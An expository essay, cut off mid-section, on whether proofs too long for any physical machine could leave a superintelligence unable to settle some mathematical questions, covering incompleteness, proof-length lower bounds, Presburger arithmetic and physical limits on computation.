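# Whether a superintelligence could be unable to settle some mathematical questions because their proofs are too long

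## What it takes to settle a mathematical question

Logicians can prove that some mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms but have no proof short enough for any physical machine to write down. This raises the question of whether a reasoner, however clever, could fail to answer a yes-or-no question in mathematics that does have an answer.

The question is usually asked about a superintelligence, a reasoner far better than any human at every intellectual task. Such a reasoner is still finite because it runs on matter, uses energy and has limited memory, so it cannot check every whole number one by one. Without this limit, the question would lose most of its interest.

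### Formal systems and the length of a proof

Whether a statement has a proof depends on what the prover may assume, so logicians first choose a formal system, which is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference that lets a machine check whether a text is a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. The list of axioms may be infinite. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard system for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, has an induction axiom for every formula, but a machine can recognise each of its axioms by its form. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger, and mathematicians can formalise nearly all current mathematics in it.

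A proof in a formal system is a finite sequence of formulas. Each formula is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas, so a checker can test the lines in order without needing any insight.

Proof length means the number of symbols in a proof written out in full in a stated formal system. Published proofs are abbreviated. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, quote the logician Jeremy Avigad's remark that "an informal proof is a form of data compression" and note that unpacking one can take skilled people a great deal of work. A statement may have only long proofs in one system and a short proof in another, so calling it "too long to prove" means little without specifying the system.

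A proof can take much longer to find than to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check every step of an argument. (The number of lines is not strictly the proof's length, because the code abbreviates much that the checker has to expand.) Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese summary of Alpöge's announcement, dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough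 to 15 November. Other mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since the nineteenth century. Checking the proof did not require anyone to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on the day of release that nobody yet understood its many steps.

### Incompleteness and undecidability

Because a machine can check proofs, it can also search for them, though crudely. It can generate every possible text in order of length, check each one, and stop when it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation. With unlimited time, it will find such a proof if one exists. Two theorems from the 1930s limit which questions this search can settle.

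Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that every consistent formal system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.) The theorem applies to PA and ZFC, assuming they are consistent. Adding axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system, if consistent, still leaves some statements unsettled.

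Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns provability in one particular formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common reading, that some truths are beyond all proof, as a misunderstanding. Any statement that is unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. But we need some reason to believe a new axiom, and proving an arithmetical truth that ZFC cannot prove would take methods that mathematicians today would not accept without question.

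The other theorem, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936, is that no algorithm can take an arbitrary statement and always report correctly whether it follows from given axioms. The crude search is not such an algorithm because it runs forever on a statement that has neither a proof nor a refutation, and an observer watching it run has no general way to tell whether a proof is still to come. Systems like PA and ZFC have an effective test for whether something is a proof, but no effective test for whether a statement is a theorem. Suber warns readers in *Gödel's Proof* not to confuse the two kinds of test.

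The two theorems are closely related. Poonen (2012) explains in *Undecidable problems* that if every statement in an undecidable family had a proof or a refutation, the crude search would always stop and would therefore decide the family, which no algorithm can do. So infinitely many members of the family have neither. The literature uses "undecidable" both for a single statement that the axioms leave open and for a family of questions that no algorithm answers throughout. A less ambiguous term for a statement that a given formal system can neither prove nor refute, at any length, is "independent".

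### Four situations an open question can be in

Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question and has fixed a formal system in which to answer it. Four situations are possible.

- The statement is independent of the system. The continuum hypothesis is the standard example for ZFC: it is the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between the size of the set of whole numbers and that of the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it contains neither a proof nor a refutation.
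- The statement has a proof, but only an infeasible proof, one too long for any physically possible machine to produce. Gödel's methods supply an example, a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in the system of fewer than, say, 10<sup>100</sup> symbols.
- The statement has a short proof that is hard to find. In 2018 someone asked on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this for all sufficiently large even numbers, but only on the assumption of a generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then proved it with neither restriction, and its first write-up filled two pages.
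- The statement has a proof within easy reach. The number 667,071 is not prime, because it equals 3 × 222,357.

The two-page proof is an example to treat with a little caution. The news report is based on an online announcement, although the proof has reportedly passed a check in Lean. The proof is also written in ordinary mathematics and relies on known theorems, so it would be much longer if someone wrote it out symbol by symbol.

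The idea that proof length limits every reasoner depends only on infeasible proofs, not on independent statements. The two are easily confused because both can leave a true statement that no one has proved, and both draw on Gödel's work. Terminology adds to the confusion, since *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, by Dean and Naibo, uses "practically undecidable" for theories that an algorithm can decide in principle. The phrase appears in a discussion of a 1974 warning about AI by the computer scientist Michael Rabin.

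A machine with unlimited time and memory would search forever for a proof or disproof of an independent statement, and only a new axiom would help. The same machine would eventually settle a statement whose proof is infeasibly long, because a proof from its existing axioms exists. A real machine can fail to settle the second kind of statement because the proof has more symbols than it can handle. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that some statements are unprovable, but it is not about the length of proofs, so it does not by itself show that some proofs are too long for a superintelligence.

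Nothing obvious about an open question shows whether it has a feasible proof, has only infeasibly long ones, or is independent of the standard axioms. Before November 2026, nobody could have ruled out that the Riemann hypothesis was independent of ZFC, or that its shortest proof was infeasibly long. It turned out to have a proof that is enormous by human standards but that a computer can check in half an hour. So a long record of failed attempts is rather weak evidence that no feasible proof exists.

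### Existential and universal statements

The logical form of a statement affects what could settle it. An existential statement (logicians write Σ<sub>1</sub>) claims that some whole number has a given mechanically checkable property, so if it is true, one example confirms it. A universal statement (Π<sub>1</sub>) claims that every whole number has a given property of this kind, so if it is false, one counterexample refutes it.

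Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach put it to Leonhard Euler in 1742, and it was still open in September 2026. A machine can check any single even number by trying the finitely many pairs of positive whole numbers that add up to it. If none of those pairs consisted of two primes, the conjecture would be false, but checking even numbers one at a time cannot prove it because there are infinitely many of them.

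A true existential statement is never independent of a system like PA, because an example and the calculation that checks it together form a proof. Poonen applies this to a polynomial equation that one could write down in principle. If ZFC is consistent and its theorems about whole numbers are true, then ZFC can prove neither that this equation has a solution in whole numbers nor that it has none. The equation therefore has no solution, since a solution would give a ZFC proof that one exists. By the same reasoning, showing that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would also show that it is true.

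A true existential statement may still be infeasible to prove in the obvious way, by giving an example, because the smallest example may have more digits than any machine can store. A cleverer proof may still be available. A true universal statement can't be proved by finding an example and needs a general argument. Dean and Naibo conclude that brute force alone cannot confirm such a statement. They also point out that brute force can be used to look for a proof, because proofs can be encoded as whole numbers, which makes the claim that a given statement has a proof in ZFC itself existential. A machine can search for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture as it searches for a counterexample, by checking one candidate at a time.

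Many questions have neither form. The Collatz conjecture is that for every starting number there is some number of steps after which a certain simple process reaches 1. The continuum hypothesis is not about whole numbers.

### Having the right answer and knowing it

In one sense, no single yes-or-no question is hard for a computer. Take Goldbach's conjecture again, and consider two programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". One of them instantly gives the correct answer. Poonen uses this to explain why it makes no sense to call a single question undecidable in the algorithmic sense. The same argument applies to any finite set of questions, as an appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) shows. For ν questions there are 2<sup>ν</sup> possible lists of answers, some program prints each list, and one of those programs gets every answer right. Only an infinite family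 of questions can therefore be undecidable in this sense.

The difficulty is knowing which program to trust, so Dean and Naibo define an open question as a statement that we have neither proved nor refuted, regardless of what programs exist.

Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, gives an example from physics of a correct program that nobody can certify. In a square grid of quantum particles, neighbouring pairs obey fixed energy rules. The rules are frustration-free if, on grids of every size, a single state of the whole grid gives all the pairs their lowest energy at once. Shiraishi proved that for particles with a given number of basic states there is a cutoff size, such that rules which pass this test on a grid of that size pass it on every grid. A program that tests the rules at the cutoff size therefore decides correctly whether they are frustration-free.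 Shiraishi also constructed rules that are frustration-free exactly if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC, if consistent, contains no proof of its own consistency, so it contains no proof that these rules are frustration-free. For particles with the number of basic states used in these rules, one can prove in ZFC that a cutoff exists but, if ZFC is consistent, one cannot prove that any particular number is a cutoff. The obstacle here is independence rather than proof length, but the example shows that merely knowing a correct program exists can be of little use.

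Settling a mathematical question means obtaining a proof or refutation that others can check. A superintelligence that printed "yes" for Goldbach's conjecture and happened to be right would not have settled it. Testing a very large number of cases would not settle it either, although the tests might give good reason to believe the conjecture.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows what a check involves. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics formalised in Lean.) Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement expresses the real Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles without errors, that its final theorem is exactly that statement and not an easier one that resembles it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped the conclusion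 in as an assumption. By this standard, Alpöge and Claude have settled the Riemann hypothesis. A separate 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which Quanta Magazine describes as entirely human work, appeared on the same day but had not yet settled it, because other mathematicians had not finished checking the proof.

Mathematicians often want more than this. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, because the rules of its million-dollar prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", and that the Lean proof does not answer it. His objection is fair as a point about understanding, but the yes-or-no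 question is still settled.

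## Why some short statements have only enormous proofs

Some short statements have only long proofs, although mathematicians often find ways to shorten the first proof of a theorem. Logicians have a short argument that no computable function of a statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

### No computable bound on proof length

In a formal system with infinitely many theorems, some must have long proofs simply because there are only finitely many texts of N symbols or fewer, for any number N. Infinitely many theorems therefore have no proof that short. Most of these theorems are very long themselves, so it is more informative to compare the length of a proof with the length of the statement it proves.

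Suppose there is a computable function f such that every theorem with n symbols has a proof with at most f(n) symbols. Computable means that some program works out f(n) for every n. The function can otherwise grow as fast as we like. For example, f(n) could be 10<sup>n</sup>, or a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below.

No consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic has such a guarantee. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, already called the argument well known. It goes like this:

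1. Assume that f is computable and that every theorem with n symbols has a proof with at most f(n) symbols.
2. Take any statement S, count its symbols and compute f(n).
3. List every text with at most f(n) symbols. The alphabet is finite, so the list is finite.
4. Check each text on the list to see whether it is a proof of S.
5. If one of them is, S is a theorem. If none is, S is not a theorem, because a theorem would have had a proof on the list.

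This procedure always stops and always gives the right answer, so it would let a machine decide which statements are theorems. Church and Turing showed that no machine can do this, so the assumption in step 1 is false. Without f, the crude search through all texts has no point at which it can safely stop looking for a proof.

So for every computable f, some theorem has a shortest proof longer than f(n), where n is the theorem's length. There must be infinitely many such theorems. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could correct f with a table of their proof lengths, and the result would be a computable bound for every theorem, which cannot exist. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, add that no algorithm can tell which theorems are the exceptions. They also use the argument, with f(n) = n<sup>2</sup>, to show that the ratio between the length of a shortest proof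 and the length of its theorem is unbounded, which settles a question that a 1982 article had left open.

Chaitin describes the same fact with a function he calls e(n). Only finitely many theorems have at most n symbols, and each has a shortest proof. The longest of these shortest proofs has e(n) symbols. This is a definite number for every n, but no program can compute it, and no computable function stays above it.

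The argument doesn't identify any particular theorem with a long proof, or show how long a statement must be before its shortest proof can be enormous. Every theorem of fewer than a million symbols might still have a proof that fits in a notebook. The argument also doesn't show whether the theorems with enormous proofs are worth proving. In a mailing-list post, *length of proofs*, Friedman (1998) reproduces a short 1983 note by the mathematician Joel Spencer about the belief that "short interesting theorems have short proofs". The theorem doesn't refute this belief, because the short theorems that lack short proofs might all be uninteresting.

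### Gödel's sentence about its own proofs

Gödel's methods give an actual example, the sentence "This sentence has no proof in PA of fewer than N symbols," where N is 10<sup>130</sup>. No physical machine could write down that many symbols. Calude and Staiger point out that 10<sup>80</sup>, a crude estimate of the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, is already too many, even with one symbol on each particle.

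The word "this" has to be expressed indirectly, because the language of PA can refer only to numbers. Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that claims about formulas become claims about numbers. Let D(x) be the formula "The sentence obtained by putting the number x in place of the variable in the formula with code x has no PA proof of fewer than N symbols." D is itself a formula, so it has a code number, d. D(d) is then a claim about the sentence obtained by putting d in place of the variable in the formula with code d. That formula is D, so the sentence is D(d) itself. D(d), called G from here on, is therefore the claim that G has no PA proof of fewer than N symbols.

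If PA is consistent, G is true. Suppose PA had a proof of G with fewer than N symbols. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry out any finite calculation, so PA would also prove that G has a proof with fewer than N symbols. That is the negation of G, so PA would prove both G and its negation and would be inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore has no proof of G with fewer than N symbols, which means that G is true.

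It follows that every PA proof of G has at least N symbols. We still need to show that PA proves G, since otherwise G would just be another independent statement. G is a claim about the finitely many texts with fewer than N symbols, so it can be proved in PA by checking each text in turn and showing that it is not a proof of G. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, this proof would cover roughly 20<sup>N</sup> texts. There are much shorter proofs, whose length is only some fixed power of N, but none has fewer than N symbols.

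The argument for the truth of G took only one paragraph, while a proof of G in PA needs 10<sup>130</sup> symbols, because the argument used the assumption that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Adding this assumption as an axiom makes a short proof possible, as a later section explains.

G itself is short. It takes one line in English and more in the symbols of PA, because one has to spell out "is a PA proof of" in terms of addition and multiplication, but the length of that part hardly depends on N. N adds little, since it can be written as a product of 130 tens. PA's standard numeral for N, however, is a zero with one symbol in front of it for each unit, which would make G longer than N symbols. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, therefore uses a binary notation, in which N takes 432 digits.

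PA also has a short proof that G is provable in PA. If G is true, PA can prove it by checking every text with fewer than N symbols. If G is false, it has a proof with fewer than N symbols, so PA proves it too. This reasoning can be formalised briefly in PA because it doesn't depend on which case holds. Dean and Naibo credit the general phenomenon to Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971): for some statements S, there is a short proof that S is provable, but every proof of S is astronomically long.

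PA has no general rule that permits the step from "PA proves G" to G. For G in particular, no short PA proof of this step can exist, because combining it with the short proof that G is provable would give a short proof of G. Dean and Naibo call statements of this kind contrived, which seems right, since nobody would ask whether G is true except to make a point about proofs. Dean and Naibo also observe that the construction of such a statement shows that it is true, although formalising this reasoning requires a stronger system.

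### Statements that no short contradiction exists

Finite consistency statements are a related family, but they are less odd because they do not refer to themselves. For a formal system T and a number n, the statement Con<sub>T</sub>(n) is the claim that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent, all these statements are true, and T can prove each of them by checking finitely many texts. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, however, T cannot prove the claim for all n at once.

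Checking every text takes a number of steps exponential in n, but Pudlák found proofs whose length is at most a fixed power of n, for a class of formal systems that includes PA and ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). According to Krajíček and Pudlák (1989), one might have suspected that no proof could do much better than checking every text.

An argument about truth can replace the search. A proof with at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited depth, meaning that logical operations are nested only so far inside one another. For formulas up to a given depth, T can define truth reasonably briefly. T can then prove that its axioms of that depth are true and that its rules lead from true formulas only to true ones. Every line of such a proof is therefore true, so "0 = 1" cannot be one of them. The argument doesn't establish full consistency, because each depth needs its own definition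 of truth and no single definition in T covers them all. T's proof therefore gets longer as n grows.

There is also a lower bound, which Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986. For any consistent T with enough arithmetic and easily recognised axioms, there is a number ε greater than 0 such that every proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(n) in T has more than n<sup>ε</sup> symbols. The proof uses Gödel's length sentence G. The argument above turned a short proof of G into a contradiction. If the proof of G has N symbols, the contradiction has at most about N<sup>k</sup>, for some fixed k. T can formalise this argument briefly, so a proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(N<sup>k</sup>) yields a proof of G that is only a little longer. Since a proof of G needs at least N symbols, a proof of Con<sub>T</sub>(N<sup>k</sup>) needs nearly as many.

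These bounds compare the proof's length with the number n, but the statement contains only a numeral for n. In decimal notation, 10<sup>130</sup> takes 131 digits. Adding one digit to the numeral multiplies n by about ten and the lower bound by about 10<sup>ε</sup>, so the proof's length grows exponentially with the statement's length. This exponential gap comes entirely from the compact notation for n. If n were written as a row of n strokes, the proof's length would be at most a fixed power of the statement's length.

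More compact notation makes the gap larger. Parikh's paper opens with how quickly exponentiation leads to numbers beyond experience. Its example, 67 to the power 257<sup>729</sup>, takes only eight digits to write. Pudlák shows that one can replace n with f(n) for very fast-growing functions f, provided T can prove that f always has a value and can verify its values efficiently. The statement stays short, but its proofs in T still need at least a fixed power of f(n) symbols. Unlike the theorem about computable bounds, this result produces explicit statements.

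The exponent ε is unknown, however, and a small value would make the bound weak. If ε were 0.01, the lower bound for n = 10<sup>130</sup> would be only about 20 symbols. A lower bound of 10<sup>130</sup> symbols would then require a number n with 13,001 digits, which would still fit in a few pages. Pudlák also has a sharper bound, proportional to n/(log n)<sup>2</sup>. For n = 10<sup>130</sup> and logarithms to base 2, this is roughly 5 × 10<sup>124</sup> times an unspecified constant, which does not arise for Gödel's length sentence.

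Pudlák says that finite consistency statements are "not real mathematical theorems" of the kind that would interest an ordinary mathematician, but they matter a great deal to people who study the foundations of mathematics. I would put them between artificial and natural statements.

A contradiction in ZFC would do no harm in practice if its proof were too long for anyone ever to write down. So the consistency question that matters in practice is arguably the finite one, which asks whether ZFC has a proof of a contradiction below a given length.

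A system of axioms can be inconsistent even though no one is able to derive a contradiction from it. Pudlák describes an example from a line of work that began with Parikh's paper. The example adds a new property, "small", to ordinary arithmetic, with three axioms: zero is small; if a number is small, so is the next one; and a certain enormous number, M, is not small. These axioms contradict each other, because one can show that M is small by starting at zero and adding one enough times.

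Choosing M = 10<sup>130</sup> is not enough, because there are shortcuts. Call a number a safe step if adding it to any small number gives a small number. One is a safe step by the second axiom. If k is a safe step, so is 2k, because adding 2k is the same as adding k twice. By doubling repeatedly, a proof can reach 10<sup>130</sup> in a few hundred stages rather than 10<sup>130</sup> stages. Repeating the trick at higher levels gives still faster shortcuts. But if M is a tower of twos that is itself about 10<sup>130</sup> twos high, any proof of a contradiction has about 10<sup>130</sup> symbols or more, even with the best shortcuts. The three-symbol statement "0 = 1" therefore has a proof in this system, but only an infeasibly long one. The example is artificial, since nobody would adopt these axioms for any other purpose.

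### Easily recognised theorems with long proofs

A theorem can be easy to recognise as true even if its shortest proof is enormous. Hartmanis (1976), in *On effective speed-up and long proofs of trivial theorems in formal theories*, showed that systems such as PA and ZFC have infinite sets of theorems that a simple program can recognise, although their proofs are as long as those of the hardest theorems. Hartmanis measured proof length by the amount of memory a machine uses to accept the theorem, and Calude and Staiger give a version of the result that counts symbols instead.

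A construction close to Gödel's shows how this can happen. Choose any computable function f, and write a program P that does the following when it receives a number k. P looks through all texts with fewer than f(k) symbols for a PA proof of the statement "P never halts on input k". If P finds one, it halts. If it finds none, it goes into an endless loop. (A program can refer to its own code by the same device that lets G refer to itself.)

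If PA is consistent, P never halts on any input. P could halt only after finding a PA proof that it never halts, and PA could then also prove that it halts, which would make PA inconsistent. For each k, PA does prove that P never halts on input k, by checking that the search fails and the endless loop follows. But every such proof has at least f(k) symbols, because P would have found a shorter one. The theorems are still trivial to recognise, since they all have the form "P never halts on input k", and anyone who knows how P works and accepts that PA is consistent can see that they are all true.

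The function f must be fixed first, and then we can find an easily recognised set of theorems whose proofs are longer than f allows. No single set of this kind can have proofs that outgrow every computable function. If a program can recognise the members of a set, and all of them are theorems, then another program can search for each member's shortest proof and report its length, so the lengths are themselves computable. The order of these choices is unclear in Calude and Staiger's informal summary of the result, but it is correct in their theorem.

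Calude and Staiger conclude that a theorem with a long proof need not be important or even non-trivial. The statements about P are as artificial as G, but they show that a reasoner can be unable to write a proof in a given system and still find the answer obvious for other reasons.

### Arithmetic with addition only

All the examples so far use formal systems in which no algorithm can decide what is provable. Calude and Staiger note that the theorem about computable bounds fails for decidable theories, such as the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry. If an algorithm decides which statements are theorems, one can compute a bound on proof length by finding all the theorems of a given length and searching for a proof of each, though the bound may still be enormous.

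The best-known case is Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. It can express, for example, that every number is even or odd: for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1. It cannot express Goldbach's conjecture, because defining the primes requires multiplication. Logicians have known since the late 1920s that a single algorithm can determine whether any given statement in this language is true.

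Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that every algorithm for deciding Presburger arithmetic is extremely slow on some sentences. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every such algorithm and all sufficiently large n, some sentence of length n takes more than 2<sup>2<sup>cn</sup></sup> steps to decide. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs of some true sentences, for any complete set of axioms that a machine can easily recognise. For the real numbers with addition, the corresponding bound is 2<sup>cn</sup>.

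Fischer and Rabin's lower bound on running time also implies a lower bound on proof length, because it covers nondeterministic procedures, which are allowed to make lucky guesses. If every true sentence had a short proof, such a procedure could guess the proof and check it quickly, which would make it faster than the theorem permits. In its discussion of the result for the reals, *proving that proving is hard* (2010) stresses that this is stronger than a theorem that proofs are hard to find, because the proofs themselves are huge. The bound is also unconditional, whereas many results about the difficulty of computation depend on unproved conjectures.

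Even in a language without multiplication, short formulas can describe multiplication up to a very large limit. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026) construct such formulas in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, with a method similar to Fischer and Rabin's. Multiplying x by 0, 1 or 2 requires only addition. To multiply x by a larger number y, one writes y as ab + r, where a, b and r are all small enough for the previous formula to handle, and then computes (xa)b + xr. Each stage squares the limit, so it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and so on, reaching 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> after n stages. Each stage uses the previous formula four times, which would make the formulas grow exponentially, but a rewriting method due to Robert Solovay reduces this to a single use. The length of the formula for stage n is then only a power of n. With multiplication up to such a limit, short sentences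 can describe very long computations, which makes the sentences hard to decide.

One limit on what Fischer and Rabin's theorem shows about any particular sentence is the constant c, for which their abstract gives no value. The bound passes 10<sup>130</sup> once cn reaches about 8.8. That would take nine symbols if c were 1, about 8,800 symbols (a few pages) if c were 0.001, and nearly nine million if c were a millionth.

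The other is the phrase "for all sufficiently large n". The theorem needs some such condition because a decision procedure can include a table of the answers to all sentences up to some length, and a set of axioms can include all the true sentences up to some length. The length at which the theorem begins to apply therefore depends on the procedure or the axioms. The theorem establishes how the worst case grows, and stronger axioms cannot change that. Even ZFC, which proves every true sentence of Presburger arithmetic, needs proofs of doubly exponential length for some of them once the sentences are long enough, provided that it proves no false ones. But the theorem alone does not prove that any sentence a person could write down has only infeasible proofs.

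Pakhomov and Daoud give an example that has no unknown constants but depends on a particular choice of axioms. Their sentence for the number n is equivalent to the claim that one can divide any whole number, with a remainder, by every positive whole number up to 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. They compare two sets of axioms that prove exactly the same theorems. One includes induction, which makes the proof short. Dividing zero leaves remainder 0. Going from x to x + 1 either raises the remainder by one or, if the remainder was already as large as possible, returns it to 0 and raises the quotient by one.

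The alternative to induction is a separate axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves one of the remainders 0 to p − 1 on division by p. Pakhomov and Daoud take a prime p just below the limit 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> and construct an artificial number system in which the axioms for all smaller primes hold but the axiom for p fails. So a proof of their sentence must use the axiom for p or for a larger prime. That axiom lists every possible remainder, so it has more than p symbols. For n = 9, any proof from these axioms has more than 2<sup>511</sup> symbols, or about 7 × 10<sup>153</sup>. They also show that every true sentence has a proof from these axioms of at most triply exponential length, so proof length here has a computable upper bound.

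The claim about division is as natural as any in this section, but its enormous proofs come from axioms that few people would insist on using. The bound in Fischer and Rabin's theorem holds for every reasonable set of axioms, but the hard sentences behind it are artificial. They are built to encode long computations, and they alternate many times between "for every" and "there is". *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth* (Fürer, 1982) shows that with a fixed limit on the number of alternations, the complexity drops by one exponential. The complexity is still exponential, but people seldom write statements with more than a few alternations, so the doubly exponential bound overstates the difficulty of the sentences they are likely to ask about.

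Pudlák wrote in 1998 that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak proof systems. He called it a very distant goal to prove that some well-known theorem or conjecture has no short proof in a system like ZF.

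## What no physical reasoner could write down or search through

If PA is consistent, Gödel's length sentence has no PA proof of fewer than 10<sup>130</sup> symbols. Whether a machine could ever write such a proof depends on how many operations and bits of memory physics allows it. The same limits restrict a search through every candidate proof to much shorter lengths. By the usual estimate, a computer made of everything in the observable universe could have performed about 10<sup>120</sup> operations by now, which is too few to try every text of 50 characters.

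### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, attribute this minimum heat to the reversibility of the laws of physics. A machine cannot destroy information under such laws, so it can only move the information into its surroundings, which become more disordered and warmer.

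Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A modern transistor uses about 10<sup>−16</sup> joules per operation, more than 30,000 times as much, so computers could become far more efficient. But even at that minimum, a room-temperature computer could erase only about 4 × 10<sup>64</sup> bits with all the energy the Sun will give off in its ten-billion-year life, about 10<sup>44</sup> joules.

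Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in steps that could also run backwards, so in principle computing requires no minimum amount of energy. But real machines make errors, and a machine that corrects an error has to erase the record of it. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that this means erasing about ε log(1/ε) bits per step, where ε is the chance of an error. With one error in 10<sup>15</sup> steps, a machine could take about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps for the heat of one erased bit. This is far less heat than erasing a bit at every step would release, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

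### The limit on operations per second

Energy also appears to limit how fast a computer can run. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc<sup>2</sup> with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and conjectured that no computer can process more than about 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second for each gram it contains. According to the review article *Quantum speed limits* (2017), other physicists have largely disputed his derivation.

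Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, gave a rigorous bound. They asked how soon a quantum system can reach a state that a measurement could tell apart from the starting state with certainty. A quantum state is a sum of parts, each with a definite energy E<sub>n</sub> and a weight p<sub>n</sub>. Each part rotates like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

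S(t) = Σ p<sub>n</sub> e<sup>−iE<sub>n</sub>t/ħ</sup>,

where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π. The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) = 0, which means that the weighted hands cancel out. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x ≥ 0, to each part and added up the results. The hands cannot cancel before t = h/4E, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

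A system can alternate between two states at this rate. If it must pass through a long series of different states, each step takes at least h/2E, which allows about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps per second for each joule. One gram of matter has a mass-energy of 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, so it could take about 3 × 10<sup>47</sup> steps per second. Bremermann's conjecture was therefore about the right size, despite the faults in his derivation.

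The theorem is proved, but using it as a speed limit for computers assumes that each operation takes the machine to a state fully distinguishable from the last. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three such states. At every moment the system is in a broad superposition of many stages of the calculation, so one more operation hardly changes its overall state. Idle steps before and after the calculation ensure that none of the work is done at the start and that all of it is very probably done at the end.

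The ratio of speed to energy in Jordan's system grows in proportion to G, without limit. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap the speed of computation, and that a firm cap needs further assumptions, such as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. His design needs at least one quantum bit of memory for each operation to keep track of the stage it has reached, so it saves energy by using more memory, which is also scarce.

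### The observable universe as a computer

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the energy limit to all the matter from which a signal could have reached us since the Big Bang. The calculation is short if one ignores small factors:

1. The average density of the universe is about 10<sup>−27</sup> kilograms per cubic metre, and the radius of the region is roughly the speed of light times the age of the universe. Counting mass as energy, the region contains about 10<sup>68</sup> joules.
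2. This energy allows about 10<sup>102</sup> operations per second.
3. The universe is about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old, so its matter can have performed at most about 10<sup>120</sup> operations.

Running many processors in parallel doesn't raise the total amount of computation. If a million processors share the energy of one, each runs at a millionth of the speed.

How much information a system can store depends on its entropy, which measures how many different states it can be in. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10<sup>90</sup> bits if it were turned into radiation, the most disordered form it could take. Including gravity might raise this to as much as about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, but physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity with which to check.

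By this estimate, the universe has not performed enough operations since the Big Bang to write out a proof of 10<sup>130</sup> symbols.

### Assumptions that could change the estimate

Lloyd's figure covers only the past. In his model, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, because more matter comes into view. This growth will not continue forever if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because distant galaxies will eventually move out of reach for good. The cosmological constant drives this acceleration, and *PHYS771 Lecture 20* points out that it was ignored in an older picture in which the density of matter alone decides the fate of the universe.

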